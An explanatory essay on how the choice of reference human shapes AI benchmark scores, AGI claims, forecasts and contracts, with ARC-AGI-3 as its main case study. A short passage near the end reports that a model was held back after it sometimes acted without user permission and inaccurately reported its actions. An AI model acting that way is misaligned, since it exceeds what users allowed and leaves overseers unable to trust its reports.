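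People also compensate for weaknesses by choosing work that suits them. Someone who is bad with numbers can become a carpenter and pay an accountant. A system meant to replace every worker can't avoid the jobs it is bad at, so it makes sense to require a minimum level in each ability those jobs need. If a system is only claimed to be as generally intelligent as a person, requiring the human median in every ability would be unfair, because most people fall below the median in at least one.

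## How far a change of reference human changes a score

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for people and machines, is a good recent example of how much a score can depend on the reference human. Its makers changed their reference human within weeks of release and published much of their data on human players.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The games are based on an idea from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system gains new skills, given what it already knows. If one person learns a card game in three rounds and another needs 300 rounds to play as well, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

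Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released the games in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". As in many other definitions, "a human" could be almost anyone. To turn the definition into a score, ARC Prize had to find people and decide whose efficiency to use.

### The games and the players

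ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public and 110 are kept private by ARC Prize so developers can't prepare their systems for them. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

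ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game finished, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Participants had one attempt at each game and had never seen it before. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games.

A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two of about ten people finished every level. The designers revised or dropped games that failed this test.

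### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize correctly says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but the selection rule guarantees this. Suppose a teacher tries 400 exam questions on groups of ten students and keeps only the questions that at least two students in a group get right. Students can then solve 100% of the exam, even if the average student would score 20%.

ARC Prize's table lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten players who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another, and in 15 of the 25 games fewer than half of the players finished. The private games are deliberately harder, so their success rate is probably lower.

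The 42% somewhat understates how well people did, because it excludes partial progress. In the game that only 2 of 14 people finished, four others completed eight of the nine levels.

The human who solves 100% is therefore a composite. One pair of people may have finished the first game and a different pair the second, and nobody has to have finished both. The 100% is easy to mistake for a typical score. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably score >90%".

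The same confusion arose over ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's previous benchmark. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60%, although each task had been solved by at least two people. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* adds that its author knows of no one who has scored 100% on the 120 tasks used to rank AI systems.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best AI systems scored below 1%, and many people compared that figure with the 100% for humans. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that the two numbers are on different scales. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure measures how few moves a system needed.

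### From the second-best player to the median

For each level that an AI system finishes, ARC Prize compares its number of moves, *a*, with the number in the human baseline, *h*:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for any length of time before making one. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count more, with the fifth weighted five times as heavily as the first. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works.

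At first, *h* was the number of moves that the second-best player needed. ARC Prize had left out the best player so that one brilliant or lucky run wouldn't set the standard. But the second-best run could also be lucky. In at least one level, players made an early choice that they had no way of judging, and the wrong choice could rule out a short solution. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median player among those who had completed the level.

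Suppose the second-best player finishes a level in 10 moves, the median player in 20 and an AI system in 30. With the old baseline, the second-best player, the system scores (10/30)², or 11%. With the new one, the median player, it scores (20/30)², or 44%. Without the squaring, the scores would be 33% and 67%, so the change of baseline would double the score instead of quadrupling it.

The new baseline is still well above the typical participant, because the median excludes people who gave up or ran out of time. If four of ten players complete a level, the baseline is the third-best player, since ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two when an even number complete it. That player did as well as or better than eight of the ten, so the reference human has moved only from the 90th to the 80th percentile of everyone who tried.

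If only two or three people complete a level, the baseline doesn't change, since the median player is also the second-best. This happened on the final level of 5 of the 25 public games. The change therefore makes the least difference on some of the hardest levels, which also have the most weight.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper first appeared in March 2026, and ARC Prize revised it in April. The table shows the scores in both versions.

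| AI system | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus 4.6's score doubled, and it rose from third place to first. The baseline can't be the only thing that changed, because GPT-5.4's score fell. The median player never needs fewer moves than the second-best, so switching to the median as the baseline can't lower any score.

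ARC Prize made other changes on the same day. It raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly inefficient play on another. This can't lower a score either. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) also records new versions of 15 public games, but the scores in the table come from private games. ARC Prize may have revised those too, or run the models again.

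All these scores stayed very low because the models finished so few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whichever human sets the baseline. The choice of human matters much more for a system that finishes most levels but takes more moves than people do.

### How the average tester scored

People also cite a figure of 48% for the average person, which comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), written by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders in July. They estimated it from ARC Prize's published gameplay logs but don't show the calculation.

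The estimate is plausible. It should be somewhat higher than 42%, the share of attempts that succeeded, because players earned points for the levels they completed even if they didn't finish the game. OpenAI stood to benefit from a low human score, since its own models were doing badly at the time, but the logs are public, so anyone can check the figure.

OpenAI's post gives the 48% alongside results on the public games, where its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with ARC Prize's test software and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings. A score of 38.3% looks like a clear failure when compared with "humans solve 100%", but it is four fifths of the way to human level if the reference is the average tester.

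The 48% shouldn't be compared with scores on the private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% there with ARC Prize's software, and the average person's score would probably drop too.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 55 of the private games with two different *harnesses*, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

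The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense the game record when it gets too long.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

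In a Provider Adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. In the earlier example, where the median player took 20 moves and the second-best took 10, a system this efficient would roughly match the second-best player. So Astra might have scored well even with the old baseline, though that depends on the gap between the median and second-best players on each level.

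Astra cost much more than the people it beat. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. In AI Impacts' terms, Astra reached human level at any cost on this test, but not human level at human cost.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused OpenAI of "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves.

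That accusation is too harsh for this score. OpenAI had argued for the two settings in July, more than a month before Astra's release, and ARC Prize itself ran both versions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions the settings in a footnote and says they do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. But a footnote is easy to miss, and the table above it lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8%.

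ARC Prize answered that the two harnesses serve different purposes, and it now publishes both results. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", but the foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

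### Which harness is fair to people?

The Provider Adapter seems closer to the conditions people had. Participants in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier. A person who forgot everything except a few written notes after every move would surely have needed more moves.

Other additions would make the comparison less fair. ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that let it write and run its own programs, and Astra built tools for each game, including a maze solver. The human participants had no computer to program, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

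People also saw the games as pictures, while ARC Prize's software gave the models a grid of numbers. The content was identical, as ARC Prize says, but few people would play well if they had to read 4,096 numbers after every move. *VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) replaced the numbers with images and left the rest of ARC Prize's software unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 47.3%, almost exactly OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score.

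Han and colleagues then added a memory that keeps every past image and tools for looking at them again. With these additions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, up from 40.7% with ARC Prize's software, and needed 57% fewer moves than the human baseline. The public games were already online when the companies released these models, so the models may have seen them in training. The added memory also gives the model perfect recall of past images, which people lack.

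Chollet defends testing models with as little help as possible. According to The Decoder, he argues that if ordinary humans can solve a new task without instructions or tools, an AGI shouldn't need anyone to build special software for it. This is a good argument against software designed for these particular games. In an early test using a custom harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another game. Chollet's argument is weaker against letting a model remember its own reasoning, which would help with almost any long task. And although some ordinary humans solved every game, most human attempts at the public games failed.

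### A professional tester and the world record

An older dispute about video games for the Atari 2600 console involved a much larger gap between reference humans. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called DQN on 49 of these games and compared it with a professional games tester. They set random play at 0% and the tester at 100%:

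$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. DQN's normalised score was therefore 1,327%.

DQN's scores on Atari games were compared with those of a human tester who had practised each game for only about two hours. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposed using human world records instead. In Breakout, DQN's 401.2 points are about thirteen times the tester's score but only 46% of the world record of 864, the highest score the game allows.

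The difference is even larger in Video Pinball. DQN scored 2,539% relative to the tester, but about 0.03% relative to the record of more than 89 million points. Part of this gap exists because the researchers limited the length of each game, while a record attempt can last many hours.

By 2020, programs had improved so much that DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human baseline in all 57 games of a larger set. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reported a program that beat 24 human world records. A program can therefore be superhuman in every game when compared with the standard baseline, but in fewer than half when compared with world records.

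Neither standard measures learning efficiency. DQN trained on about 38 days of play for each game, over 450 times as long as the tester practised. Under Chollet's definition, this difference would count heavily against calling DQN human-level, even in the games it played best.

### Better transcribers and better judges

In 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that a computer could transcribe telephone conversations as accurately as people. They measured the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. On calls between strangers, the error rate was 5.9% for professional transcribers and 5.8% for Microsoft's system. On calls between friends and relatives, it was 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for the system.

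To verify the figures for human error, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM had several people transcribe the same recordings and another person check the work. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports that the best transcriber's error rate was 5.1% on calls between strangers and 6.8% on calls between friends and relatives.

By this comparison, Microsoft's system had not reached human parity. It was only slightly worse than the new transcribers on the first set of calls, but it made about 60% more errors on the second. Later in 2017, Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on the calls between strangers, and other systems have since gone lower. Those results overtook IBM's human baseline on those calls, but they don't make the original announcement correct.

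In translation, a change of judges had a similar effect. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system could translate Chinese news into English as well as professional translators, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time. For *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations. When the professionals saw whole documents, they clearly preferred the human work.

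Some translation mistakes are visible only when the whole document is read. A system might translate a company's name one way in the first paragraph and another way in the third. Each sentence looks fine by itself, but a reader would think the article was about two companies. Part of the reversal therefore came from judging whole documents rather than from using better judges.

The choice of text also helped the machine. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) noted that about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Such translations tend to be simpler and easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better.

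Translation systems have changed greatly since then, so these studies don't show what current ones can do. But the problem with the judges remains. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) found that professional translators ranked systems very differently than crowd workers did, and still preferred human translations.

### Experts and skilled non-experts

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues introduced it in *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (2023) and tested two groups of people on it. Experts who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even though they could search the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

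OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% at the time. That was above human level if "human" meant a clever person with a search engine, but far below it if "human" meant a specialist. Most adults would probably have scored close to 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options.

Even "expert" can refer to different groups. Companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. In the original study, experts answered about 81% of these questions correctly, but Rein and colleagues had chosen the questions partly because experts got them right, which inflates the figure. In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates, who scored about 70%. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 78%, which is higher than OpenAI's experts but lower than the experts in the original study.

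The choice of reference human no longer affects whether the leading models count as human-level on the test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, well above the score of every group of people who have taken it.

### Newcomers and maintainers

METR measures AI capabilities by timing skilled people on tasks and then finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length is the system's *time horizon*. If a system succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

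The result depends on who does the timed work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR compared two groups on a few real programming problems from METR's own software. Contractors new to the code had to read it first, and took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, who already knew where to look.

If these ratios held for all the tasks, a system with a time horizon of ten hours measured with contractors would have a time horizon of between 33 minutes and two hours measured with maintainers.

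Contractors are the better comparison for testing a system's ability, because an AI system is usually new to the code too. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times matched the systems' successes and failures better than the maintainers' times did. But a company deciding whether to give a job to an AI system or to its own staff needs the maintainers' times, because a job that counts as a day's work on METR's scale might take an employee who knows the code an hour.

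The choice of reference human matters less for measuring progress. If contractors always took ten times as long as maintainers, switching from contractors to maintainers would divide every system's time horizon by ten, but the horizon's doubling time would stay the same. The range from 5 to 18 suggests that the ratio varies, and it may well be larger for long tasks that require a lot of background knowledge.

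### What human baselines leave out

*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. It concluded that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable comparisons between people and machines, although researchers often use such comparisons to claim superhuman performance. Common problems included small samples of people who were easy to recruit, and missing information about the participants, the test conditions and the uncertainty in the human score.

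A small sample can produce a false result even without bias. Suppose a model scores 75% on a test, and the researchers compare it with five people who score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The model beats their average of 70%. If the person who scored 50% had been ill and a colleague who scores 90% had taken their place, the average would have been 78%, and the model would have been below human level.

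Wei and colleagues, including Reuel, who criticised OpenAI over Astra's score, offer a checklist for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. ARC-AGI-3's baseline would also fall short on parts of the checklist, since it tested only about ten people per game, all in one city. But ARC Prize reported what it paid participants, how long they had and what they knew beforehand, and it released a move-by-move record of all 342 attempts at the public games. People outside the foundation needed those records to work out that most of the attempts failed.

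## How the choice affects claims that AGI has arrived and forecasts of when it will

On 3 September 2026, the day ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He guessed that people will one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", as Caporal notes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*.

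Neither man said which humans Astra had matched. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That is a fair reading of Brockman's answer, because no evidence could count against a spiritual concept. But Brockman also told an interviewer that he personally thinks "we're there". That is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on which humans the system has to match.

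### Astra and the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, so it compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years.

Many of these tests haven't been run on Astra. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain by how they built the system.

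Astra's published scores are also hard to compare with any person's ability. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks across several applications. Very few people could solve one of those mathematics problems, while many office workers do multi-step tasks every day. Astra may therefore be far better than nearly everyone at mathematics and worse than a competent clerk at office work, but showing this would require human scores on both tests.

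The proposed tests don't share a reference human either. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, which most adults could do. Nilsson's employment test compares the machine with whoever does each job. Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. To meet the bet's terms, a system needs at least one prize-level achievement.

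Within days of the claims, OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. That would describe a composite machine, which is as misleading as treating a composite human as a real person.

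### Which human each side has in mind

Seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that by "reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. The four academics, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, assume that humans have general intelligence to different degrees. If so, a machine can have some general intelligence without matching an expert or even the average person.

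They also accuse their opponents, who keep predicting that AI will fail at whatever it hasn't yet done, of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Neither this charge nor Buckner's warning about critics who keep raising the standard applies to someone who fixed a standard in advance, as Marcus did with his 2024 bet.

In reply, the blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". AGI has other meanings, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires an AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. A bus driver has general intelligence but doesn't meet that requirement, and the same could be true of a machine.

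Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, requires a higher level of skill but on a narrower range of tasks. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs taken as a whole. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch, he called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

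Mollick gave the model several long assignments. When he asked it to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. When he asked for original research, it found that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% after the state cut the registration fee from $50 to $1, apparently without a matching rise in later business activity. Its paper was 182 pages long, and it had written parts of its analysis plan after seeing earlier results, which defeats much of the purpose of a plan.

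Mollick would have been impressed to get the business plan from a team of his MBA students, and on a first read he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But students aren't the experts in his definition, so these two results are weaker evidence for his "almost" than they seem. He did rate a video that the model made from code alone as the work of a human expert.

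Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. His standard is breadth, so a system that does most things badly can still qualify. Ben Goertzel disagrees. He says that Astra is faster than he is but does only things he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Goertzel is a leading AI researcher, so a machine that equalled him would beat most people at a lot of intellectual work.

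By November, the argument had moved on to superintelligence. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Two days later, Elon Musk declared that undeniable superintelligence had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, Yann LeCun replied that there was still no car that could drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old. If the proof is correct, both men may be right about the facts, because Musk is comparing AI with the best mathematicians and LeCun is comparing it with a teenager and a child.

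The table sorts these positions by the standard each person states or seems to assume.

| Who | Verdict | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang | AGI is here | None stated |
| Agüera y Arcas | AGI came with language models | Breadth, at almost any level |
| Chen and colleagues | General intelligence is here | People in general, to whatever degree they have it |
| Mollick | Almost | Most experts, at most computer tasks |
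| Goertzel | Not yet | A creative researcher |
| Marcus | Disputes Huang's claim | Eight of ten tasks, at least one of them prize-level |
| LeCun | Disputes Musk's claim of superintelligence | A teenage driver and a young child |

### Disagreements that remain

Some of these disputes disappear once each person says which human they mean. Chen and colleagues can agree with Mollick that AI is worse than experts in some areas, since they never required it to match experts. Goertzel can accept that language models have broad abilities and still want them to be more creative.

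An Argentine opinion article in Infobae separates three things that people call AGI or superintelligence: a system that does well-defined tasks under supervision, one that can safely be left alone, and one that surpasses everybody. Only the third sets a higher human standard. The second differs from the first in reliability, which doesn't raise the standard, since an ordinary office assistant can often be left alone too.

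METR's time-horizon estimates depend heavily on the success rate required. On its May 2026 chart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours at the usual 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. Even 80% is low for work with many steps. If a system has an 80% chance of completing each of ten steps and nobody corrects its errors, it finishes the whole job only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 99% per step, it would finish about 90% of the time.

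People fail too, so these figures still need a human baseline. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Astra, describes a small San Francisco shop that was run by an AI system and lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss is weak evidence that the system falls short of a human, because many new shops lose money under human owners. The stronger evidence is that the system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately, mistakes that a careful employee with no business training would probably have avoided.

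Reliability also includes honesty about one's own work. On 28 September, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had sometimes acted without the user's permission and had sometimes reported its actions inaccurately. Greater skill would make an assistant who behaved this way more dangerous rather than more suitable for the job.

Specifying which human is meant also doesn't settle the dispute about whether current systems learn over time. Almost everyone gets better at a new job in the first few months. Current systems can save notes to a file, but Infobae argues that storing information is different from learning from experience. If that is right, the systems lack something that ordinary adults and top experts both have. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes the related complaint that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet.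 No human reads nearly that much, so his objection is equally strong whether the reference human is a schoolchild or a professor.

Agüera y Arcas could reply that a system is general if it can do many kinds of things, however it learned them. The disagreement is then about which abilities count, and comparing the system to a different human won't resolve it.

People also disagree about what test results prove. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on Marcus's Substack to the *Nature* comment, objects that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so doing well on them doesn't amount to general intelligence. The objection is sound, but it should also apply to people, since an exam doesn't prove that a student is generally intelligent. However, examiners have long experience of what people with good marks can do afterwards, and much less experience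 of this with machines.

Even for professional work, it is getting harder to check how models compare with people. GDPval originally measured how often a model's work equalled or beat an expert's, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. In September 2026, the company Artificial Analysis replaced the human professional with an AI model as the fixed point of the scale in its version of the test. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor on this version. That ranking can help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show whether either one matches a professional.

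### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of AGI have the same problem. Huxiu notes that three OpenAI executives gave three different answers within about ten days about how close the company was to AGI. Sam Altman told *Time* that OpenAI was not quite there but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there. Then Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Huxiu takes such disagreement as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, because a machine that had reached the threshold would end the argument. But people who set different thresholds would keep arguing at least until a machine had passed the highest one.

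Formal surveys and forecasting sites do state their standards. Metaculus, where people forecast future events, has two well-known questions about AGI. The first is when a single "weakly general" system will do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do: pass a Turing test, answer questions that require common sense, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn an Atari game in under 100 hours of play. In July 2026, the forecast was August 2028.

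The second question is about tasks that "at least some humans" can complete. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test with skilled interrogators, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve interview-level programming problems. The forecast date was October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses a much stricter standard, under which a system counts as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast for AGI's arrival, assuming it comes before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction.

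*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to doubt that a higher human standard means a later date, even though these dates fit that pattern. For the paper, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* "better and more cheaply than human workers", and others estimated when machines would meet the same criterion for every *occupation*. The reference human was the same in both questions.

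The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, or very little later.

| Forecast | Human standard | Date |
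|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Typical college-educated person | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | At least some humans | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 90th-percentile professional | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Human workers | 2116 |

The two wordings produced answers 69 years apart. People who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Grace and colleagues don't know whether that explains the gap.

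The other questions also differ in more than which human they use as the standard. The second Metaculus question requires a robot, while the Forecasting Research Institute leaves out work that is mainly physical. The first Metaculus question bars systems that have seen more than a few SAT exams in training, which would rule out many capable models for a reason unrelated to their ability. The forecasters differ too, since anyone can answer on Metaculus, whereas AI Impacts surveyed published researchers, before most of the models that people now call AGI were released. These dates therefore don't show how much of the 18 years between Metaculus's 2032 and the experts' 2050 is due to the higher human standard.

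A forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doesn't fit this pattern. He avoids the term AGI and predicts "powerful AI", which he has compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. His reference human is far above the 90th-percentile professional, yet his date is more than twenty years earlier than the experts'. He would presumably expect AI to meet the easier standard even sooner, so the different definitions make the gap look smaller than it is. He and the median expert disagree about how fast AI is improving, and their dates would still differ if they used the same reference human.

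### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

For several years, a great deal of money could have depended on the definition of AGI. Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI.

The exact standard was never clear to outsiders. Huxiu reports that the contract never clearly defined AGI, and that in 2023 the companies added a second trigger, based on profits of around $100 billion. In February 2026, they said in a joint statement that "the contractual definition of AGI" remained the same. If that definition followed OpenAI's charter, it still left open which humans a system had to outperform.

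OpenAI also had a reason to prefer a low standard, since it would gain from declaring AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide. A panel that compared the system with the median worker could confirm AGI years before one that compared it with the best worker in each field.

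OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and under the October terms these payments would end once the panel had verified AGI. The choice of human could therefore have decided whether OpenAI kept $2 billion of every $10 billion in revenue or paid it to Microsoft.

The panel never had to choose, because in April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that replaced the trigger with dates. Microsoft keeps its licence, now non-exclusive, through 2032 and receives payments through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. Brockman confirmed this in September, telling reporters that the term "AGI" no longer triggered anything in a contract. By then, OpenAI could announce an AGI era without affecting what it owed Microsoft.

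### Superintelligence in US law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep the old term.

For now, "super intelligence" means what "AI" already meant. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term uses an existing statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. Because this definition has no human standard, an email filter that predicts which messages are spam would seem to qualify as super intelligence.

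The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the proposal must address whether to change or replace the statutory definition of AI. But the order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and only Congress can change the statute.

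No proposed definition seems to have become public by late November. Trump instead announced that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

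A rival proposal in Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's summary doesn't specify which human. If a court took "human" to mean an ordinary adult, the ban might already cover several products on sale. If it took the word to mean the best expert in each field, companies could build much more capable systems without breaking this part of the law, though a second part would still ban any system capable of overthrowing the government.
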